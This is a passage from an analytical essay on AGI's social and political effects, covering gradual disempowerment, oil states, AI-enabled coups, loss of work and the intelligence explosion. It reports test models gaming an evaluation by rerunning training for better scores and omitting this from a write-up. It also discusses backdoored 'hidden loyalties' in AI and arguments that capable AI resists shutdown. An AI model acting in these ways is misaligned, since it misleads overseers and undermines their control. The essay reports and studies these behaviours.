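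Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how strong or fast they would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But people could still vote in the early stages. If office workers lost their jobs before governments had automated much, they could elect politicians who promised to restrict AI. The argument therefore holds only if people notice too late, or if companies and foreign competition are strong enough to overcome their opposition.

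### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more concerned with the people who would own or tax the machines. They argue that governments and large firms look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting.

Oil revenue weakens the first reason. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its citizens, so its government can prosper with little more than wells, roads and a port. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AGI to give every government similar incentives. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue, while oil supplies about 30% in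 Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share of revenue as oil does in these countries, governments would have less financial reason to care whether their citizens were educated or healthy.

They think the effect would be stronger than that of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. They also argue that although parents may well keep wanting human teachers, a government with no use for educated workers would have little reason to fund schools.

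Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. But those countries may have been less democratic for other reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from the 1970s, when many governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits.

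If Andersen and Ross are right, the deciding factor is whether the money goes directly to the government. Private companies own most AI compute, so the comparison would apply only where governments taxed those companies heavily or took them over. Otherwise, the companies would have the money, and citizens would have to worry about the companies' power as well as the state's.

Norway is the standard counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the most prosperous in the world. Drago and Laine accept the example and attribute Norway's success to timing. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that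 those with relatively strong democracies did not. Today's rich democracies would be in much the same position when AGI arrives as Norway was when it found oil. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, because few countries are as well governed as Norway and freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

Norway is only a partial test of their theory, because its people still provide most of the state's revenue and staff its hospitals and army. Its history is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not that one would survive if nobody's work were needed. The badly governed oil states are also only a partial test, since they still depend on some of their people.

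Oil-rich autocracies differ widely from one another too. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear for their survival, and the Sultan of Oman had faced an armed rebellion.

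Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect anyone after AGI. A ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the fear has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make rebellion hopeless. Their argument is persuasive for autocracies, but it depends on machines that can suppress a revolt, not only machines that can do office work.

### Seizing power without soldiers

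*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country. Would-be dictators have always needed many other people to carry out their orders, and those people can hold back in ways that obedient machines would not. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders held back from dragging legislators out, and the legislators voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police.

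Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey the president personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the army later buys. If those systems helped develop their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The leaders of an AI company might also keep its most capable system to themselves, which would give them the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers and strategists that nobody else could match.

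*AI-enabled coups*, the report's summary, names heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters and says established democracies could be at risk. Such a coup could happen before the whole economy is automated, while most people still have jobs and pay taxes, because automating the army, the police and some key offices would be enough.

A coup may be easier to guard against than a gradual shift in power, because someone has to attempt it. Developers can train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties, and governments can require that several independent bodies have access to the most capable models. These measures would not stop a democracy from lawfully handing over one function after another.

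Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that rulers will be able to do without people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that AGI "does not hold out the promise of truly post-human bureaucracy". They see large language models, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relations among people, and expect imperfect machines to clash with equally imperfect institutions. If so, a ministry that used AI for everything would still need people to correct the AI's mistakes, and those people could still refuse to cooperate. This seems a good description of AI in government so far, but it depends on a forecast about the technology's limits that readers who expect AGI will probably not share.

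### Whether useful people have had more power

All three arguments assume that rulers share power with people they need, which history only partly supports. Slave owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people but gave them no political rights, because overseers and militias could punish those who refused to work. In the First World War, British munitions factories relied heavily on young women, but the 1918 law that first gave British women a vote in national elections excluded those under thirty.

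*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is the best-known account of why elites shared power. In its account, the rich of nineteenth-century Europe could respond to unrest with force, concessions or an extension of the vote. Concessions alone were not convincing, because the rich could take them back once the crowds went home. Extending the vote made the concessions believable, since poorer people could vote to defend them. Britain widened the vote in 1832 and 1867, both times after riots.

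In this account, people gained power because they could revolt. Industrial work helped because factories brought workers together in cities and strikes were expensive, but people's usefulness as workers was not decisive. A more defensible version of the premise is that people have influence when they can refuse to cooperate and cannot easily be forced to. On that reading, automating the police and the army is more dangerous than automating offices, so a country that used AI in every bank and law firm but kept an army of conscripts would be safer than one that kept human lawyers but had an army of drones.

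Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also offers some reassurance, because it holds that the vote was extended to give people power that would outlast the threat of revolt. But in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they argue that the rich have more reason to overthrow a democracy when inequality is high, because voters will then try to tax them more. If most income went to the owners of compute, and everyone else lived on taxes from it, the owners would have a very strong motive to overthrow democracy, and AI might also give them the means.

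### Votes, shares and promises made in advance

Retired people are the most obvious counterexample to the idea that influence depends on usefulness. They don't do paid work or serve in the army, but governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Property works similarly, since shareholders receive the same dividends whether or not anyone needs their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that laws and votes have force only because judges, officials and police officers carry them out. If AI systems did that work, a right could stay in the constitution but lose its practical effect. Pensioners also live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to draw pensions themselves one day, so their example does not show what would happen if nobody worked. It still counts against the gloomier claim that governments would abandon people as soon as they stopped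 being profitable, because it shows that people can keep political influence for decades after they stop working, as long as institutions keep functioning.

Another proposal is to give everyone a legal right to an income or a share in AI companies before workers lose their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues object that this only shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which would no longer need people's taxes and could use their dependence against them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind rivals that reinvested the money. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, which concludes from the history of inequality that large reductions have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

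Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The dividend was less secure than many Alaskans had thought. But they could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had campaigned on restoring the full payment. Shares that people owned outright would protect them better than a payment that politicians must approve each year, provided that courts remained willing and able to enforce their ownership.

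Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for as long as possible. They want developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, individuals to control their own AI systems, and democratic institutions to be strengthened before the change comes. AI would help workers only as long as a person working with AI achieved more than AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measures, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but they write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

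### The dispute over handing power to AI

In late 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should voluntarily hand some power to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, later published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that most of the industry expects AI to take over running companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, adding that he despised it.

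Ball argued that people who hold this view have overestimated the speed of change. He said that anyone who had learned five or ten years ago what AI can now do would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed developer at a large AI company who holds the view that Ball rejects. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He found it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

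The dispute became public on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive less once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and that it would likewise be wrong to keep control of other decisions if AI could save more lives.

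Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, he said that when lives depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". He also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

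Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* in Newsweek (Castro, 2026).

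Amodei replied the same day. Castro quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes AI governing society, but often favours AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even then, he said, it might be necessary to slow or stop AI that threatened severe job losses or that developed its own successors without adequate supervision.

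Amodei also complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Anthropic said that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

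*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams's December blog post, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Amodei's published remarks are more limited. Most concern particular decisions, and the passage about distributing resources describes a possibility.

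Amodei and Altman now say much the same thing about who should govern, and both their companies sell AI that takes over more and more work. The distinction between governing and completing a task is harder to maintain than either man's statements suggest, because much of governing consists of individual tasks, such as deciding whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit. If an AI system decides every application and the ministry no longer employs anyone who could do the job, a minister who disagrees with the results will have to rely on that system, or another one, to find out what went wrong.

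## What people would lose besides income if machines did the work

Suppose machines did all the work and a democratic government paid everyone a comfortable income. An accountant would have the same money as before, but she would no longer have an office to go to, colleagues to have lunch with, or clients who relied on her. Some people worry about AGI because it could take these things away, and a guaranteed income would not replace them.

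### What a job supplies besides pay

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. In about three-quarters of the families, nobody had a job. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging. When the researchers asked men to write down how they had spent the day, many could hardly account for it. The women, who still had households to run, kept a firmer sense of time.

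Jahoda later called earning a living the "manifest" function of a job, since it is the reason people give for having one. She also identified five "latent" functions, which jobs fulfil without anyone intending it. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists them:

- a time structure for the day, the week and the year;
- regular contact with people outside the immediate family;
- a collective purpose, meaning a part in aims larger than one's own;
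- status and identity;
- required activity.

People may find the daily structure that work provides surprisingly hard to replace. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* explains that schools and then employers set people's timetables from early childhood, so many cannot organise their own time when a job ends.

People can still get all five without an employer. *Which theory is best?* describes a study by Ian Miles of unemployed men in Brighton, England, whose well-being depended strongly on how much access they had to them. Someone who runs a youth football club, for example, has most of them. Some of the connection may run the other way, since a depressed man is less likely to run a football club. Some jobs also don't supply all five. *Is working from home changing the meaning of work?* points out that people who work from home keep their pay but may lose some of the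 social contact, shared purpose and routine.

### Separating the job from the wage

Marienthal's villagers lost their wages along with their jobs, so poverty might explain much of their apathy. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann tracked a group of Germans through the late 1980s and found that lower income explained only a small part of the fall in life satisfaction after a job loss. They compared people with their own earlier selves, so they could rule out the explanation that unhappy people are more likely to be unemployed. Fear of future poverty, which a guaranteed income would remove, was harder to rule out as a cause.

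*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra, 2022) gives more direct evidence from an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. It compared refugees who got two months of paid work, refugees who got a similar amount of money without work, and a control group. Work improved the refugees' psychological well-being, but money alone did not. Two-thirds of those who had worked were willing to continue without pay. However, a refugee camp offers few other ways to fill a day, so the work probably mattered more there than it would in a city with more to do.

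Part of the harm of being out of work seems to come from other people's expectations. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they were already out of work. Once retired, they were no longer expected to work. If no adult were expected to work, this kind of harm might largely disappear.

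### The case for welcoming the end of work

John Maynard Keynes expected most of this trouble to come from habit. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. This would solve, or nearly solve, the "economic problem" of meeting basic needs, and people would have to learn to live well without that struggle. Keynes thought this would be hard because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". He suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to satisfy people's need to do something.

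Keynes was about right on living standards, but full-time employees in rich countries still commonly work 35 to 40 hours a week, not the fifteen he predicted. He had noted that people feel some needs whatever others have, but that other needs come from wanting to be ahead of others and may have no limit. Even fifteen hours may be more than people need for their mental health. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), by Kamerāde and colleagues, followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that about eight hours of paid work a week brought most of the mental health benefit of a job. If AI left only a little work, sharing it widely might preserve many of the benefits besides income that Jahoda described.

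The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that we should welcome the end of work. He defines work as activity people do for pay or in the hope of it, so he has no objection to effort itself. He objects that employers have too much power over their staff, that jobs are increasingly insecure and unfairly paid, and that work takes over people's free time and thoughts. He doubts reform can fix this, because workers and firms have to compete with others who accept the same conditions.

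Many workers would agree with at least some of that. Bryson and MacKerron, in *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2017), used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain at random moments what they were doing and how they felt. Of forty activities, paid work ranked second lowest for happiness, above only being ill in bed. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), by Knabe and colleagues, found that unemployed Germans rated their lives much lower than workers did but felt about as good over a day, because they spent more of it on things they enjoyed. These findings are compatible with Jahoda's theory, because a tedious job can still give people friends, a place in society and a weekend to look forward to.

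Retired people are the largest group who live without jobs, and many of them live well, as do many people with inherited money. But people who are free to stop working often carry on. Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 10,000 kronor a year less. These examples suggest that a secure income without a job does most people little harm if they can choose when to stop. It may do much more harm to a forty-year-old who has just lost a career.

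Danaher does accept that automation could take away something valuable. If machines make the discoveries and cure the diseases, people have fewer chances to achieve anything that matters to others. He proposes a life centred on games, broadly understood to include sports, crafts and other pursuits whose goals people choose for the challenge. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Games would supply activity, company and even status, since good players earn admiration, but they would be less able to replace the accountant's knowledge that her clients need her.

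### When nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom discusses this last difficulty in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people have no practical reason to make an effort at anything. A retired teacher still has to exercise to stay healthy and practise to learn the piano. With sufficiently advanced technology, a drug could keep her fit and a device could give her the ability to play. She might even wonder whether her grandchildren would be better off with a robot that never lost its temper.

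Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have more pleasure and richer experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as climbers do when they refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. Some real purposes might also survive because they involve a particular person. If a friend wants you at her wedding, a machine cannot go in your place. How comforting this is depends on how much people value being needed compared with enjoying themselves, which no experiment can settle. Deep redundancy would also require technology well beyond AI that can do every desk job. After ordinary AGI, people's situation would probably be closer to that of today's retirees, at least at first.

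### Who should stop first

If work brings both benefits and misery, there should be a point at which a given person is better off stopping. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work*, look for that point by imagining a planner who wants to maximise total well-being. The planner keeps someone in work as long as the goods that person produces add more to well-being than the person would gain from leisure. As machines make society richer, extra goods add less to well-being, and people's labour also becomes less valuable. The planner therefore phases out work gradually, beginning with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, so a dishwasher who hates the kitchen would stop long before a surgeon who loves operating.

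*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* contrasts this with welfare systems that push the least productive people into jobs. It also allows for Jahoda's latent functions. People who enjoy the structure and purpose of work could keep working for its own sake, and governments might have reason to encourage work if it holds communities together or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. In the long run, Korinek and Juelfs would prefer that society find other ways to provide these benefits.

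Under the proposed order, the first people to stop working would live on public money while most of their neighbours still had jobs, and they would mostly be people who already had low status. They would be in much the same position as the long-term unemployed Germans who felt better once they could call themselves retired. A government that followed the planner's advice would have to make it respectable, as well as affordable, to stop working before others did.

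### Mathematicians after September 2026

Mathematicians are already finding out how it feels when machines can do the central part of their work. In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no genuinely new idea from a language model. Seven months later, OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described a loss other than income when he wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports.

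Younger mathematicians are worried about both. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The table combines figures from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). The percentages leave out people who skipped a question.

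| Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in their research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first question was whether that chance had risen or fallen over "the last couple of months". A drop from 90% to 85% therefore counts the same as a drop from 60% to 10%, and the result doesn't show how many will leave. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They were volunteers, and upset people may have been more eager to take part. Their mood may also have changed since, because almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more results, and all of them answered before the proof of the Riemann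 hypothesis in November.

Much of what respondents feared in the survey reported in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) was ordinary unemployment. One compared the $40,000 a year it costs to employ a postdoc with $2,000 for a professor's AI use. But respondents also described losses that a salary would not make up for. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had been working on for months, and everyone agreed to tackle it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed a complete AI-generated proof. Other researchers had stopped discussing unfinished work or listing ideas for future research in their papers, because they feared that somebody with a good model would do the work first. When doctoral students took a difficulty to their supervisors, the supervisors told them to ask the AI.

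In Jahoda's terms, these mathematicians were losing social contact and shared purpose while they still had their jobs. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu recalls friendships from summer camps where young people struggled with hard problems together. Sharing that kind of struggle is difficult when anyone can look up the answer in an hour.

One survey question comes close to separating the loss of a job from the loss of what makes it worthwhile. Some senior mathematicians expect people to take up "proof digestion", turning machine-made proofs into explanations that humans can follow. There would be plenty of this work, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of computer code. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do only this. Some doubted that anyone would pay for it for long, or that people would still be needed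 even for this, so their answers partly reflect fears about employment.

Their reluctance is a little surprising, because respondents most often said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third. One of them explained the difficulty by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, an image DeepTech repeats. Every plank is sound, but a walker who has never touched the rock in the valley will not understand why the bridge has to be there.

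Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want the profession to care less about who proved something first and more about understanding, judgement and teaching, and to hire people on the strength of talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* also found many optimists among more than twenty mathematicians interviewed in the summer, before the September announcement. Etingof and Gerovitch's plan could restore status and shared purpose if universities adopted it and kept paying for the posts. Otherwise the outcome may be closer to what the mathematician Daniel Litt fears. He told a reporter that there was a chance of "human expertise in mathematics" disappearing altogether (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

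### If everybody stopped at once

Nobody has observed a rich society in which almost no one has a job. The evidence about how individuals cope without their work is conflicting, and it may not apply to such a society. Today, a mathematician who leaves the field can still become a teacher or a programmer, and a retired person lives among people who work.

Being out of work might be easier if many other people were too. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British men less when more people around them were unemployed. Free time is also worth more when others have it. In *Time as a Network Good* (2014), Young and Lim found that unemployed Americans cheer up at weekends almost as much as workers do, probably because their friends and families are free. If everyone were free on weekdays too, a person without a job would have less reason to feel lonely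 or ashamed.

But most people in Marienthal lost their work at the same time, and the village still fell into apathy. Its people were poor and had grown up expecting to work in a factory, so a prosperous society that had time to prepare might do much better. The magazine Dazed quotes the academic James Smith, who saw the lockdowns of 2020, when governments paid many people to stay at home, as a distorted version of the life after work that writers had imagined. The lockdowns weren't a much fairer test, because most of those people expected to go back to their jobs and couldn't visit their friends.

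The effect on children is perhaps the hardest to predict. Today's retired people learned to keep appointments, finish dull tasks and get along with strangers partly because they needed to earn a living. Children who never expected to need a job might learn these things from sport, music or looking after relatives, or they might not learn them as well. They would not miss working life as their parents did, so they might report being happy in surveys even if they lacked abilities that their parents valued.

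## Loss of control, misuse and rivalry

AI could do serious harm even if everyone kept a job, an income and a vote. It might pursue goals that nobody intended or help people commit crimes they couldn't commit today, and the companies and states that build it might take risks because they fear falling behind their rivals. These dangers are connected to the automation of work because AI research is cognitive labour. AI that could do all cognitive labour could also design its own successors, and people might then have very little time to deal with problems.

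### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that condition in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* and objected that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

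Economists now write the argument as an equation for the quality of AI software, A:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves, E is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects the next discovery. If φ is 1, a given effort always improves the software by the same percentage. If φ is lower, ideas get harder to find and the percentage shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that is available only once.

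Now suppose AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The speed of improvement is then proportional to A^(λ+φ), and the percentage growth rate to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it equals 1, growth is steady, and if it is less than 1, growth gradually slows.

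In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case where λ + φ is above 1. They take λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, and assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months. Since λ + φ is 1.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

With the same numbers, λ + φ can also come out below 1. Research needs both researchers and chips for experiments, and the number of chips cannot grow as fast as software improves. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute supplies about two-thirds of the research input. If the stock of chips stays fixed, only a third of λ counts, so λ + φ falls to 0.46 and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last.

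| Doubling of software quality | λ + φ = 1.39 | λ + φ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 92 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 23 years |

By the end of the ninth doubling in the faster case, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. The formula cannot hold forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 19 months, and Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits would end the acceleration at some point. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so two-week doublings would have to come from improving existing models.

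Such curves have misled people before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper.

### How strong the evidence for an explosion is

The data do not show whether the true figure is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates imply an explosion in all three fields if compute is no obstacle, but in two of them the 90% range includes values that rule one out. They measured research effort partly by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress.

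Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends heavily on whether clever researchers can make progress with fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Their first calculation suggested that researchers can easily substitute for compute. For the second, they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the leading models, and the result suggested that researchers cannot substitute for compute at all. In that case, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The study had only 27 data points, and they do not claim to know which calculation is right.

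*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that an intelligence explosion would make each improvement cheaper, whereas companies have been spending more for smaller gains. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. However, gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. The rising cost is better evidence, but it comes from years when people still did most of the research.

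A figure below 1 would not guarantee slow change either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a similar equation to technology in general, with values that put λ + φ at −0.65, far below the threshold. Even with those values, if the effective number of researchers grew fivefold every year because companies kept adding chips and better models, a decade would bring more progress than 300 years at the normal rate. Software progress can accelerate by itself only above the threshold, but that matters less while people keep adding hardware.

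In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers were divided over the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely and 24% gave it about an even chance.

All of this assumes AI that can do a researcher's whole job, which today's models can't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older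 techniques. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Newer models that probably knew the published method did better but still failed to match its results, so models seem to struggle with carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

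The test covers a single invention, and AI already does a lot of more routine research work. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI working under only broad human supervision did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August. If time horizons keep lengthening as fast as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, AI will be able to attempt much longer projects within a couple of years, but it is much less certain to have good ideas for them.

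### From a wrong goal to a loss of control

Many people would welcome an intelligence explosion if the machines it produced did what their makers wanted. The argument that the machines might not, and that people could lose control as a result, depends on several premises, any of which a reader can reject.

The argument about loss of control begins with the claim that people will build AI that pursues goals over long periods with little supervision. Companies already sell agents that work unsupervised for hours, because customers would rather delegate a whole project than approve every step. This demand makes people less likely to build only narrow tools that answer a question and stop, though doing so seems a sound way to avoid the danger. A hospital, for example, can use a program that reads scans without giving it any authority over patients.

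The next step in the argument is that some of these systems will have the wrong goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts put his argument to 1,322 researchers in 2023, and 54% said the problem it describes was very important or among the most important in the field, while 5% said it was not a real problem.

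The Midas story fits modern language models less well, however, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A model that manages a warehouse can easily infer that its owner doesn't want it to cut costs by locking the fire exits. But models don't always act on what they have learned about people's wishes. In Epoch AI's test, the models' reasoning showed that they recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and they went ahead anyway. That is far from a plan to harm anyone, but it shows that a better understanding of people's wishes will not solve the problem by itself.

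Russell also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. This argument applies much more to open-ended goals than to limited ones, since a system asked to book a flight has no use for vast resources. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also had doubts. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

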